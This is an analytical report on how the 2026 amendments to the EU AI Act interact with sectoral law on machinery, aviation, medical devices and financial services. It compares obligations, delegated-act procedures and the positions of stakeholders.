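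Under the adopted law, the Commission is to resolve the overlaps for medical devices and toys through delegated acts. Two press reports of the May 2026 political deal, Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* and Markeviciute's *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, wrongly said it would use "implementing acts". The agreed text, which appeared a few days later in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), already provided for delegated acts.

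Whether the Commission uses an implementing act or a delegated act affects who can stop it. A committee of national officials supervises the Commission's implementing acts, and Parliament cannot veto them. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act under Article 2(13) by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. An act adopted at the deadline might therefore not be final until February 2028, six months before manufacturers have to comply. No draft appears to have been public by early December 2026.

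### Machinery's move to Section B

Machinery law covers industrial robots, forklifts, woodworking machines and much other equipment in factories and warehouses. The new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must use delegated acts to add AI requirements to Annex III of the regulation, which contains its health and safety rules.

Trade unions opposed the move. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) position. They describe a forklift with AI emergency braking that fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. Articles 10 and 12 of the AI Act, on data and logging, deal with such problems.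 Ståhl and Romani argue that machinery law has no equivalent, so the move leaves workers waiting two years for protection.

If the delegated act is adopted on time, machinery will be covered no later than lifts and toys, whose duties under the AI Act start on 2 August 2028. This weakens the complaint about waiting. The real disadvantage is that the duties for machinery begin only if the Commission adopts an act and neither Parliament nor the Council vetoes it, while those for lifts begin on that date whether or not the Commission acts. A veto of the machinery act would leave machinery with no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements, whereas a veto under Article 2(13) would leave the full AI Act in force for the product concerned.

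Ståhl and Romani write that the Commission "has launched a proposal" for the machinery rules. They may mean the mandate in the amendment, since they also write that nobody yet knows how the requirements will carry over. No draft seems to have been public by early December, as with Article 2(13).

Lawmakers specified which parts of the AI Act the new machinery rules must reflect. The omissions matter about as much as the list.

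| AI Act duty | Must machinery law reflect it? | What covers it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the system (Articles 8 to 15) | Yes | |
| Quality management and keeping logs (17, 19) | Yes | |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents (72, 73) | Yes | |
| Importers' and distributors' duties (23, 24) | Not named | Machinery law's own rules for them |
| Suppliers' duty to give manufacturers information and technical access (25) | Not named | Contracts between the companies |
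| Deployers' duties (26) | Not named | General workplace-safety law |
| AI expertise of notified bodies (31) | Not named | Machinery law's general rules on competence |

Some omissions are harmless because machinery law already has a counterpart. The loss of Article 26 is more serious. Article 26 requires every deployer to oversee and monitor high-risk systems and keep their logs, and it requires employers to tell workers before using such a system at their workplace. EU workplace-safety law obliges employers to provide safe equipment and train people to use it, but it was not written with AI in mind. The Commission would struggle to restore the Article 26 duties through the delegated act because it may amend only Annex III, which covers how manufacturers design and build machines and does not extend to employers who only buy and use them.

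The same limit makes some of the named duties awkward to copy. An engineer can design a machine to keep logs, but reporting a serious accident two years after the sale is the company's duty and has little to do with how the machine is built. The Commission will have to fit such duties into a list of design requirements. It will also have to decide what happens to older models, because it is unclear whether the AI Act's exemption for unchanged systems already on the market extends to new duties in a different law.

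*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, takes a calmer view than the unions. It notes that the Machinery Regulation addresses software, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence, and concludes that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, though the result depends on exactly what the delegated acts contain. Both accounts are partly right, because the Machinery Regulation does deal with AI but has nothing as detailed as the AI Act's rules on training data.

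The number of machines the new rules will cover depends on a phrase in the Machinery Regulation. The regulation requires an outside assessment for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and this requirement is one of the two conditions for high-risk status under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The phrase could mean any software developed through machine learning, or only software that continues to learn in use. The braking system in the forklift probably uses a model that stopped learning before it left the factory. On the narrow reading, it would not need an outside assessment under that entry. Unless another entry applied, it would not be high-risk and the delegated act would not cover it.

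Industry representatives consider the meaning unsettled, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-compliance company. Several industry associations asked the Commission's expert group on machinery to postpone outside assessment of these systems until at least 24 months after official guidance settles the question. The ETUC strongly opposed the request. This dispute has attracted far less attention than the move to Section B, but its outcome could take more machines out of the AI rules.

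### Can safety rules protect other rights?

The AI Act protects fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination as well as health and safety. The Commission has a new power to add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law. Lawmakers told the Commission to take the AI Act's objectives into account and to ensure a consistent level of protection, which suggests that they wanted the new requirements to protect rights too. A manufacturer could still argue in court that a rule purely about privacy goes beyond this power.

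Part of the problem disappears when a violation of rights is also a physical danger. If the forklift's camera detects people with dark skin less reliably, that is both discrimination and a defect that could kill someone. A health and safety rule can require the manufacturer to test for and correct it.

Suppose instead that the camera works perfectly and records how long each worker spends standing still. Nobody gets hurt, so health and safety rules would have little relevance, but the GDPR and employment law would apply. Annex III of the AI Act also covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers, so a separate monitoring system would be high-risk under that annex and subject to all the resulting duties. It is less clear what happens if one system both brakes the forklift and rates the driver. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from most of the Act, while Annex III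 classes worker monitoring as high-risk. The amendment sets the assessment procedure for Section A products that also fall under Annex III, but contains no such rule for Section B.

So moving a product to Section B mainly endangers rights unrelated to injury. For most machines that may be a small loss. A saw that stops when it touches skin, for example, raises few privacy concerns. The loss grows as machines carry more cameras and collect more data about the people around them.

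### Aviation's weaker instruction

The AI Act's link to aviation law is much looser. The Commission already had to consider the Act's requirements when making certain rules under the EU's civil aviation regulation. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of that regulation. When the Commission makes rules about AI safety components under those articles, it must ensure that the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act are "taken into account".

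The Commission must adopt rules for machinery by a fixed date, and those rules must reflect the AI Act and give consistent protection. It does not have to adopt rules for aviation, but if it does, it must consider the AI requirements and could presumably reject one for a good reason. The aviation instruction also leaves out quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which the machinery mandate includes. The Act's amendment to the law on tractors, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, uses the same formula as the aviation instruction.

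Treating aviation differently is defensible because authorities certify aircraft before they fly and the sector has long-established systems for investigating accidents. The European Parliament and Council wanted to avoid interfering with those arrangements. An expert regulator may also write better AI rules than legislators could put in a general law. But the looser instruction sets no minimum, so passengers have to rely on the regulator's judgment and timing. That is easier to accept in aviation than for tractors, whose makers face much less scrutiny.

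### The 2026 negotiation

The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained targeted changes to clarify how the AI Act works with other EU laws, but it did not move machinery to Section B. The Commission also promised guidance on applying the laws in parallel. Parliament went much further in the position it adopted on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). One of its amendments would have abolished Section A and moved every law in it, including those on medical devices, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*.

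The German government pushed in the same direction. Bracy reports that in April Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives that he would seek to exempt industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". In the last weeks of the talks, negotiators argued over exemptions for medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and watercraft. The other governments' positions are less well documented, but Markeviciute writes that some accused Germany of failing to cooperate in time. MLex reports in *Safety bodies, experts warn against softening EU AI Act's overlap* that AI safety organisations and experts, some of them involved in writing the Act's standards, warned against weakening the Act's overlap with sectoral law.

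Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that moved only the machinery law out of Section A. The other Section A laws were covered by Article 2(13), which postponed the argument by referring it to the Commission. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and adopted no other amendments, according to a note by the Council of the EU the next day.

Expertise is a good argument for sectoral treatment. People who assess robots know how robots injure workers, and they can turn a vague duty such as "appropriate" accuracy into a useful rule about stopping distances. Small manufacturers also benefit from having one rulebook and one authority to ask. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE made a similar argument for medical devices, noting that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized and would still face overlapping duties.

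Ståhl and Romani make the usual reply, that the AI Act already allowed companies to combine the work. Article 43(3) had given Section A products a single conformity assessment, which undercuts the most common argument for the move, that manufacturers would otherwise need two. But this does not fully answer the argument from expertise. Even with a single assessment, manufacturers still have to work with two sets of definitions and two laws that courts may interpret differently.

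The best argument against sectoral treatment is that it replaces existing rules with rules that someone still has to write. A common law gives every product the same minimum, and everyone can see its weaknesses. With separate rules, the Commission has to repeat the work for each sector, and an industry can lobby for a weaker version where few outsiders are watching. The consumer organisation BEUC raised a related concern in May that future delegated acts could undermine the Act's safeguards.

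Defenders of the machinery deal can answer that lawmakers limited the Commission's freedom. The Commission must reflect named articles by a fixed date, and manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery law has its own AI standards. Ståhl and Romani respond that a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They are right about that, so how well workers are protected will depend mostly on how the Commission drafts the delegated act.

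The recitals give the "specific nature" of the sector as the reason for moving machinery, but do not explain why lifts or pressure equipment are less specific. The choice looks more like a political compromise than a judgment about where the overlap was worst. Neither side could draw on much experience of how Section B works, because the articles that require the Commission to consider AI requirements in the laws on cars, trains and aircraft began to apply only on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment came into force.

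## Is an AI medical device regulated twice?

From 2 August 2028, most AI medical devices will have to satisfy two EU laws, unless lawmakers first adopt a pending proposal that would exempt them from most of the AI Act. One assessment and one technical file will cover both, but the laws' requirements only partly match.

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers products from sticking plasters to body scanners, including software with a medical purpose. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022, covers laboratory tests. Software can fall under either, depending on what it analyses. A program that reads chest X-rays falls under the MDR, whereas one that looks for cancer cells in images of a tissue sample falls under the IVDR.

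### How the device class decides the AI class

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low to high risk, and the IVDR uses classes A to D. The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device can declare compliance itself. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above need a notified body.

Software has its own classification rule, Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

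Suppose the X-ray triage tool looks for collapsed lungs. If it misses one, the patient goes to the bottom of the radiologist's queue and may get much worse while waiting. Class IIb therefore seems likely, and a cautious assessor could argue for class III. The tool is high-risk under the AI Act in either class, and would be even in class IIa, because all three require a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and diagnostic tests need one.

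The AI Act's high-risk category is therefore much broader than the highest device class. A class IIa device is "low to medium risk" in device law but is subject to the same AI Act duties as a class III device. Recital 51 of the AI Act notes this mismatch and states that the high-risk label does not raise a product's class under the MDR. Simple class I products, such as an app that estimates a user's fertile days, are among the few medical programs likely to fall outside the high-risk category.

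A hospital may also avoid the high-risk label by building the tool itself. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices from outside assessment if a health institution makes and uses them internally and meets certain conditions. Since Article 6(1) of the AI Act covers only products that need such an assessment, it seems not to cover the hospital's own tool, even if the tool runs the same algorithm on the same patients as a commercial device. Annex III could still cover the tool if the hospital uses it to triage emergency patients.

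### The two laws, requirement by requirement

In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, where national device authorities meet, and the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act, published joint guidance on how the AI Act and medical device law fit together. The guidance treats the laws as complementary and encourages manufacturers to build the work the AI Act requires into the systems they already run for device law. It is not binding, and it predates the 2026 amendment, so some of the dates it gives are no longer correct. The comparison below is based on the texts of the two laws.

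| Requirement | MDR | AI Act | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A process for the device's whole life, covering health and safety | The same kind of process, also covering fundamental rights | Partly the same |
| Data quality | Clinical data must be sound and relevant to the intended patients | Training, validation and test data must be relevant and representative, with a search for bias | Partly the same |
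| Clinical evidence | Required for every device, in proportion to its risk | No equivalent | MDR only |
| Human oversight | The design must reduce errors by users | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Partly the same |
| Automatic logging | No general duty | Required | AI Act only |
| Quality system | Required | Required, with procedures for managing data | Partly the same |
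| Keeping documents | 10 years, or 15 for implants | 10 years | The same for most devices |
| Later changes | The notified body approves changes that could affect safety or performance | A new assessment after a "substantial modification" | Partly the same |
| Duties of the hospital | Few; mostly national law | Oversight, monitoring and keeping logs | AI Act only |

The two laws overlap most on risk management. Both define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both require the manufacturer to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings. A company that has already analysed what happens when its tool misses a collapsed lung has no reason to repeat that analysis, but it must also assess risks to rights, such as discrimination against a group of patients.

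The MDR mostly requires data on the finished device, whereas Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to develop it. Suppose the tool misses collapsed lungs more often in women because most of its training images came from men. A good clinical evaluation would find the problem if the manufacturer reported results for women separately, but an average across all patients could hide it. Article 10 requires the manufacturer to look for such bias in the data and correct it. The AI Act also gives the notified body access to the training data when necessary. The manufacturer could use one set of test images for both laws, so the additional work is mainly documenting the training data and explaining the choices behind it.

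Device law is stricter than the AI Act about whether a tool helps patients. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on software, the manufacturer must show that the finding the software looks for is linked to the patient's condition, that the software detects it reliably, and that the results remain valid when the intended users operate it. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but no proof of medical benefit, so a tool could meet its Articles 9 to 15 and still be clinically useless.

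The AI Act's human oversight requirement need not conflict with patient safety. Article 14 requires a way to interrupt the system, and a patient could come to harm if an automated insulin pump simply stopped. But the article requires the system to halt "in a safe state" and lets the manufacturer fit the oversight to the risk and context, so the pump could return to a fixed dose instead. None of the requirements in the table makes it impossible to comply with both laws.

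### Updating the software

Later changes are harder to reconcile because each law has its own test for when a change needs review. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the X-ray tool after several hospitals buy new scanners. Under the MDR, the notified body must approve the new version if the change could affect safety or performance. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer needs a new assessment only if the original assessment did not plan for the change and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the tool's purpose. If the system continues to learn in use, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer defined in advance and the notified body has assessed.

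A planned update could therefore need approval under device law but no new assessment under the AI Act. If the tool was already on the market before August 2028, there is also the question of whether the update is significant enough to end its exemption from the AI Act's high-risk duties. A manufacturer may have to apply all three tests to a single update and record each result.

### The proposal to move devices to Section B

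On 16 December 2025, about a month after it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed a reform of both device regulations, COM(2025) 1023. Most of the proposal concerns ordinary device law, but the text circulated by the Council of the EU shows that Article 4 would move the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The May 2026 deal on the omnibus kept both regulations in Section A. Taylor Wessing wrote afterwards that the status of AI devices was "now settled", but the device reform could still move them to Section B.

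If lawmakers adopt the move, Articles 9 to 15 will no longer apply directly to the X-ray tool. Neither will the AI-specific parts of the quality system or the supplier's duty under Article 25 to help the manufacturer. The hospital will no longer have Article 26 duties to oversee the tool and keep its logs. The tool will still be classified as high-risk, and it will still need a notified body and clinical evidence under the MDR.

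In return, the proposal would let the Commission set AI requirements for medical devices through delegated and implementing acts, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June. It would also name cybersecurity among the safety requirements and allow sandboxes for emerging technologies. The notified body and the manufacturer would, "where appropriate", agree a plan for future changes in advance. This would bring device law closer to the AI Act's treatment of planned updates, and is useful whichever list devices end up on.

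How much protection survives depends on how the Commission uses its powers. If it copied the AI Act's rules on training data and logs into device law, little would change for manufacturers of the X-ray tool, except that they would have only one law to read. If it did nothing, those rules would no longer apply to the tool. The Commission does not have to use a power unless lawmakers attach a deadline, as they did for machinery.

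The Commission gave little evidence for this part of the reform. Its summary of the proposal mentions the move in one line, without explanation. The Commission decided that an impact assessment was neither necessary nor appropriate, partly for reasons of timing, and described the reform as a set of targeted measures with "no viable alternatives". But there is an alternative for AI devices, because Article 2(13) now lets the Commission cancel duplicated duties one by one. The move would make that power redundant for medical devices.

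The Commission estimates that the quantifiable measures in the reform would save more than €3 billion a year. This is poor evidence for moving AI devices to Section B, because the figure covers the whole reform, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The public consultation is not much better evidence. Companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 submissions, and a consumer organisation sent one. Respondents supported more consistency between device law and AI law, but that does not show that they wanted an exemption.

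### Lower classes and lighter checks

The reform could also remove some devices from the AI Act's high-risk category. It changes the classification rules so that some products, including some software, fall into a lower class. Devices that move from class III to IIb, or from IIb to IIa, would keep their status under the AI Act because they would still need a notified body. If a device moved from class IIa to class I, the manufacturer could normally declare compliance by itself, so the device would no longer meet the second condition in Article 6(1) and would lose its high-risk status.

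If lawmakers adopted the new classes but left devices in Section A instead of moving them to Section B, any software that fell to class I would still lose its high-risk status under the product route. Sterile class A diagnostics would also no longer need a notified body, but few of them are likely to contain AI, since the class consists mostly of products like specimen tubes.

The two changes could place heavier AI duties on less dangerous emergency triage software, which Annex III also covers. The amendment leaves unclear whether Article 2(2) takes priority over Annex III. If it does, a class IIb tool in Section B would be exempt from most of the AI Act. A class I tool would still face the full AI duties under Annex III, because the exemption applies only to products that are high-risk under Article 6(1). Few emergency tools would probably end up in class I, but lawmakers could easily rule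 the problem out.

Products that still need a notified body would face lighter checks. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body would examine the technical file of one representative device, which in some cases could stand for a company's entire portfolio. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, audits could take place remotely, and a manufacturer with no safety problems might have a surveillance audit only every two years. Manufacturers could also use a wider range of clinical data, including published studies without peer review.

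Reviewing only a sample of a company's devices makes sense for bandages but is riskier for AI, because two programs with the same architecture and interface can fail on different patients if their training data differ. A notified body that closely reviewed a company's X-ray tool would learn little about how well the same company's software reads brain scans.

The proposal would also make it easier for hospitals to use devices they build themselves. A hospital could transfer such a device to another institution if patient safety or public health justified it. More patients could then encounter AI that no outside body had checked and that the AI Act's product route does not cover.

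### Where the proposal stands

Parliament's public health committee (SANT) approved its amendments on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the amendments largely keep the Commission's text. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. This suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B, or something close to it.

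As of June, Parliament planned to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

The Council's progress report shows that in June several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, although some wanted to give the Commission more power to set AI requirements. Health ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026), a Cypriot news report. In *Medizinprodukte*, published the same day, TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the changes but criticised the ministers for lowering AI safety requirements.

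The move therefore has a better chance than it had in the spring. In the May deal, Parliament gave up its March plan to move devices, but now the Council's position also seems to relax the AI rules for them. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a common text. The Commission's powers over AI requirements may be the hardest part to agree on, because governments have questioned several of the new powers in the proposal.

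### One pathway or two?

The industry association MedTech Europe favours regulating AI devices through device law. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, its director for digital health, Olbrechts (2026), argues that the question has always been how to regulate medical AI well, not whether to regulate it, and praises Parliament's March position for leaving room for innovation. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* makes a legal case for the same approach, predicting that complying with both the AI Act and device law would add complexity and delay products.

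The industry's best evidence comes from the MDR's history. When the regulation took effect, there were too few notified bodies, which delayed certification. Some critical devices disappeared from the market, and lawmakers extended the deadlines for older products several times. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. The extended MDR deadlines fall on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on device class, and the AI Act's duties for devices begin between those two dates. Notified bodies could be finishing the old backlog just as manufacturers ask them for their first AI assessments.

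But this is mainly an argument about capacity. If the Commission wrote the AI Act's data requirements into the MDR, the same notified bodies would have to check them and would need the same data scientists to do it. A single law would spare notified bodies a second designation and manufacturers a second set of definitions. To reduce the work much further, the Commission would have to drop some of the requirements.

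TÜV-Verband's strongest objection is to the combination of changes. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) described the move as a "Sektor-Exit", a whole sector leaving the AI Act in the slipstream of a device reform. By December the association was objecting to the loss of AI rules together with the reduction in independent checks. Several of its members are notified bodies that earn money from these checks, so it has an obvious interest in keeping them, just as manufacturers have an interest in paying for fewer. But several governments, which have no such interest, were also cautious about the cumulative effect of the simplifications, according to the Council's report. TÜV-Verband would prefer to reduce testing and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, and to keep close scrutiny for newcomers. Many AI companies are newcomers, so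 they would benefit least.

Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, made a related complaint about Parliament's earlier attempt to move devices to Section B. It warned that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without any meaningful high-risk obligations. That fairly describes what would be left of the AI Act, but it understates device law, which would still require a company to prove to a notified body that its X-ray tool works. The move would remove narrower protections, which are the search for bias in training data, the automatic logs and the hospital's duty to supervise the tool.

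The German Medical Association (2026) raised a separate concern about timing. It asked lawmakers to delay any move until rules for AI in medical devices, and for its use, have taken effect. Otherwise, it argued, there would be a period in which neither the AI Act nor device law set AI requirements. The move cannot take away any protection before 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for devices begin. If the reform passes in 2027, the Commission may have about a year to write replacement rules before patients lose any protection. The slow start on the machinery rules suggests that a year may not be enough. Lawmakers could remove the risk by making the move take effect only when the replacement rules do.

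## Do the AI Act and financial supervisors ask banks and insurers for the same things?

Financial supervisors and the AI Act often require the same procedures, such as testing a model and keeping records, but for different reasons. Supervisors mainly want banks and insurers to stay solvent and deal fairly with customers, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Lawmakers gave finance its own arrangements in the original Act and left them almost unchanged in 2026, although they are still debating how the Act should apply to medical devices.

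### Which financial uses are high-risk?

Annex III lists two financial uses: scoring individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

Most other financial AI falls outside the high-risk category. Annex III does not mention trading, car insurance or loans to companies, and Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, points out that it expressly excludes fraud detection. Recital 58 also excludes models that calculate how much capital a bank or insurer must hold. A bank's software for ranking job applicants does count as high-risk, but under Annex III's employment heading.

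The boundary is least clear for simple statistics. Many lenders use logistic regression, which calculates the probability p that a borrower will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the borrower, such as income or past missed payments, and each b is a weight that the lender estimates from earlier loans. In March 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked lawmakers to exclude such regressions from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. It argued that anyone can see how each factor affects the result, and that banking supervisors already examine these models closely. It would still treat a regression as high-risk if it is part of a more complex AI system.

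This argument is stronger on opacity than on discrimination, because a formula that gives a large weight to postcodes is easy to read but may still penalise areas where most residents belong to a minority. Lawmakers did not add the exclusion to the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system already exclude some uses of regression, but Hogan Lovells warns that it can still be unclear whether the Act applies when a company combines statistical techniques with automated inference or decision-making. Cautious lenders may therefore treat a traditional scorecard as high-risk AI.

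### Using financial law to meet AI Act duties

The AI Act lets banks and insurers meet some of its duties through the governance rules they already follow, and it normally assigns enforcement to their existing national supervisor.

| AI Act duty | Rule for regulated banks and insurers |
|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Following financial governance rules satisfies ten of the thirteen elements |
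| Keeping technical documentation (18) | They keep it with the records that financial law requires |
| Keeping logs (19 and 26(6)) | They keep these with the same records |
| Monitoring a system in use (26(5)) | Following financial governance rules satisfies the duty |
| Requirements for the system (9 to 15) | These apply, but the risk process can be part of an existing one |
| Assessing the impact on fundamental rights (27) | This applies in full |

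Complying with financial law counts as complying with the AI Act only for the rules on quality management and monitoring. The rules on documents and logs specify only where banks and insurers must file them.

The European Commission's *Article 17* sets out the elements of the quality system in full. Financial rules satisfy ten of them, including procedures for testing the AI system and managing its data. Those procedures are almost as specific to AI as the three elements that banks must still meet under the AI Act, such as incident reporting. A bank that relies on financial rules must also take the Act's harmonised standards "into account". Lawmakers did not explain what that means, so a careful bank will probably still read the new standard on quality management.

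Article 27 of the AI Act adds a duty that most private companies do not have and that has no close equivalent in financial law. Before first using a high-risk system to score borrowers or price life and health insurance, a bank or insurer must assess whom the system could harm and how, and plan what to do if the harm occurs.

These concessions apply only to regulated financial institutions. A credit agency such as SCHUFA is not normally one, so it would need the complete quality management system. A bank that builds its own credit score therefore has less to set up than an agency that sells the bank an identical score.

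Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the national financial supervisor is the market surveillance authority for a high-risk system that a financial institution supplies or uses in direct connection with its financial services. Software that ranks job applicants has no such connection, so another authority may be responsible for it. Member states can also give the whole task to a different authority if they ensure coordination, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*.

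### One credit-scoring model under three laws

Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main law on bank capital, a bank that scores applicants for personal loans can use its own models to calculate its capital needs if its supervisor agrees. The bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default by the amount owed and the share of that amount it would lose. For a €10,000 loan with a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss if the borrower defaults, the expected loss is €80. If the model wrongly puts the probability at 1%, the estimate falls to €40. Repeated across thousands of loans, that error could leave the bank with too little capital.

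Model-risk rules are meant to prevent such errors. They require the bank to use representative data, have people independent of the developers validate the model, and compare its predictions with actual defaults.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, protects borrowers. It requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, using relevant and proportionate financial information. Lenders cannot base the assessment on sensitive data, such as health records, or take information from social networks. If they use automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

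The AI Act adds automatic logs, a search for discriminatory bias in the training data, and a right for the authority to inspect that data.

| | Capital and model-risk rules | Consumer credit law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk | The bank underestimates its losses | The borrower gets an unaffordable loan or an unfair refusal | The model discriminates or harms other rights |
| Data | Representative of the bank's borrowers | Relevant to the borrower's finances, not sensitive | Representative of the people affected, with a search for bias |
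| Human involvement | Staff review the model and its results | The borrower can ask for a human review | Staff must be able to understand and override the system |
| Usual authority | The ECB or a national banking supervisor | A national consumer-credit authority | The national financial supervisor |

Some of this is duplication. In its 2020 lending guidelines, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national banking supervisors, already told banks to detect and prevent bias in automated credit models. A bank that followed them carefully has done part of the work for Article 10 of the AI Act. The ban on using sensitive data in consumer credit does not have to conflict with Article 4a, because the bank can use data on ethnicity to test the model but not to decide who gets a loan.

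Changing the model is harder. Suppose the market surveillance authority finds that the postcode variable works as a substitute for ethnicity and tells the bank to remove it. The bank's capital model may use the same variable, and the bank needs its prudential supervisor's permission to change that model materially. The bank could remove the postcode from the lending score alone, but capital law requires the internal model to play an essential role in approving credit, which limits how much the score and the model can differ. The bank might have to choose between changing its capital model without permission and continuing to use a score that another authority has rejected.

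No such case has arisen, because the AI Act's duties have not started. But the European Central Bank warns that supervisors may give "potentially conflicting guidance", since they will probably examine each model at different times. It also accepts that exchanging more information would not completely solve the problem. It would be sensible to let the bank suspend the disputed variable while both authorities consider the change together, but neither law provides a procedure for this.

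### What the banking authority's comparison found

In November 2025 the EBA published a factsheet on how the AI Act fits with banking and payments law. Its staff had compared the Act's high-risk requirements with the rules on capital, governance, digital resilience, consumer credit and payments, focusing on credit scoring. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that they found no significant contradictions. The EBA called the two sets of rules complementary and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it accepted that banks might need to do some work to combine them. For 2026 and 2027 it planned to promote a common approach among supervisors and contribute to the AI Office's work.

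The comparison is good evidence that a bank can satisfy both texts, but much weaker evidence of how two authorities will apply them to one model. Less than four months later, the ECB raised the possibility of conflicting guidance. This does not refute the EBA's finding, because supervisors can disagree about a model even when the laws they apply are compatible. Hogan Lovells similarly notes that the absence of contradictions does not mean the frameworks integrate seamlessly.

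Some observers regard finance as the model for other sectors. *Implementation of the AI Act*, Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary of a study by the law professor Philipp Hacker, describes finance as an example where alignment "has worked well", because existing rules on internal organisation are enough for the AI Act's quality management requirements if the bank follows EU guidelines. That is a fair description of most of Article 17. But the summary also warns that differences between data protection law and the AI Act could complicate AI-powered risk analysis in finance.

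The concession on quality management also relies on banks' existing governance working for AI. It lets a bank satisfy some elements, including data management procedures, by following financial governance rules. But Linklaters reports that the ECB found only a few examples of firms effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models. A bank whose data procedures suit spreadsheets but not machine learning could therefore formally meet the quality management requirement. It would still have to meet Article 10, but an authority would probably discover the problem later, when it examined the model.

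Banks' behaviour also suggests substantial work remains. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that they welcomed the postponement of the high-risk duties. In November, IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reported that ISACA, an association of IT auditors and governance specialists, was urging lenders to test their credit models for bias soon, because retraining a model can take months. Retraining after the duties start in December 2027 could also count as a significant change and end an old model's exemption. Banks that find bias early therefore have some reason to fix it before the deadline, though a bank that never tests for bias can keep its old model.

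The arrangements for finance are still better than those for many products, because banks know which supervisor they will normally deal with and do not need a notified body. Lawmakers have simplified the procedures, but this does not show that financial regulation already covers what the AI Act requires.

### Insurance: similar expectations for the systems the Act leaves out

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) took a different approach from the EBA. On 6 August 2025 it published an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI (EIOPA, 2025). The opinion creates no new rules (DLA Piper, *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management*, 2025). It interprets Solvency II, which governs insurers' capital and management, together with the rules on selling insurance, digital resilience and data protection.

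EIOPA's opinion covers AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. AAE's *Consultation on EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), a summary by Europe's actuarial association, describes the same limit in the draft opinion. The opinion therefore covers software that prices car insurance or sorts claims, but leaves software that prices life or health insurance for individuals to the AI Act.

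The expectations in EIOPA's draft opinion closely resemble the AI Act's requirements. According to *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, insurers should treat customers fairly, define staff responsibilities, manage data soundly, keep adequate records and be able to explain results meaningfully. How much an insurer has to do depends on the risk, so a model that sets the price of compulsory car insurance for millions of drivers requires far more work than a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

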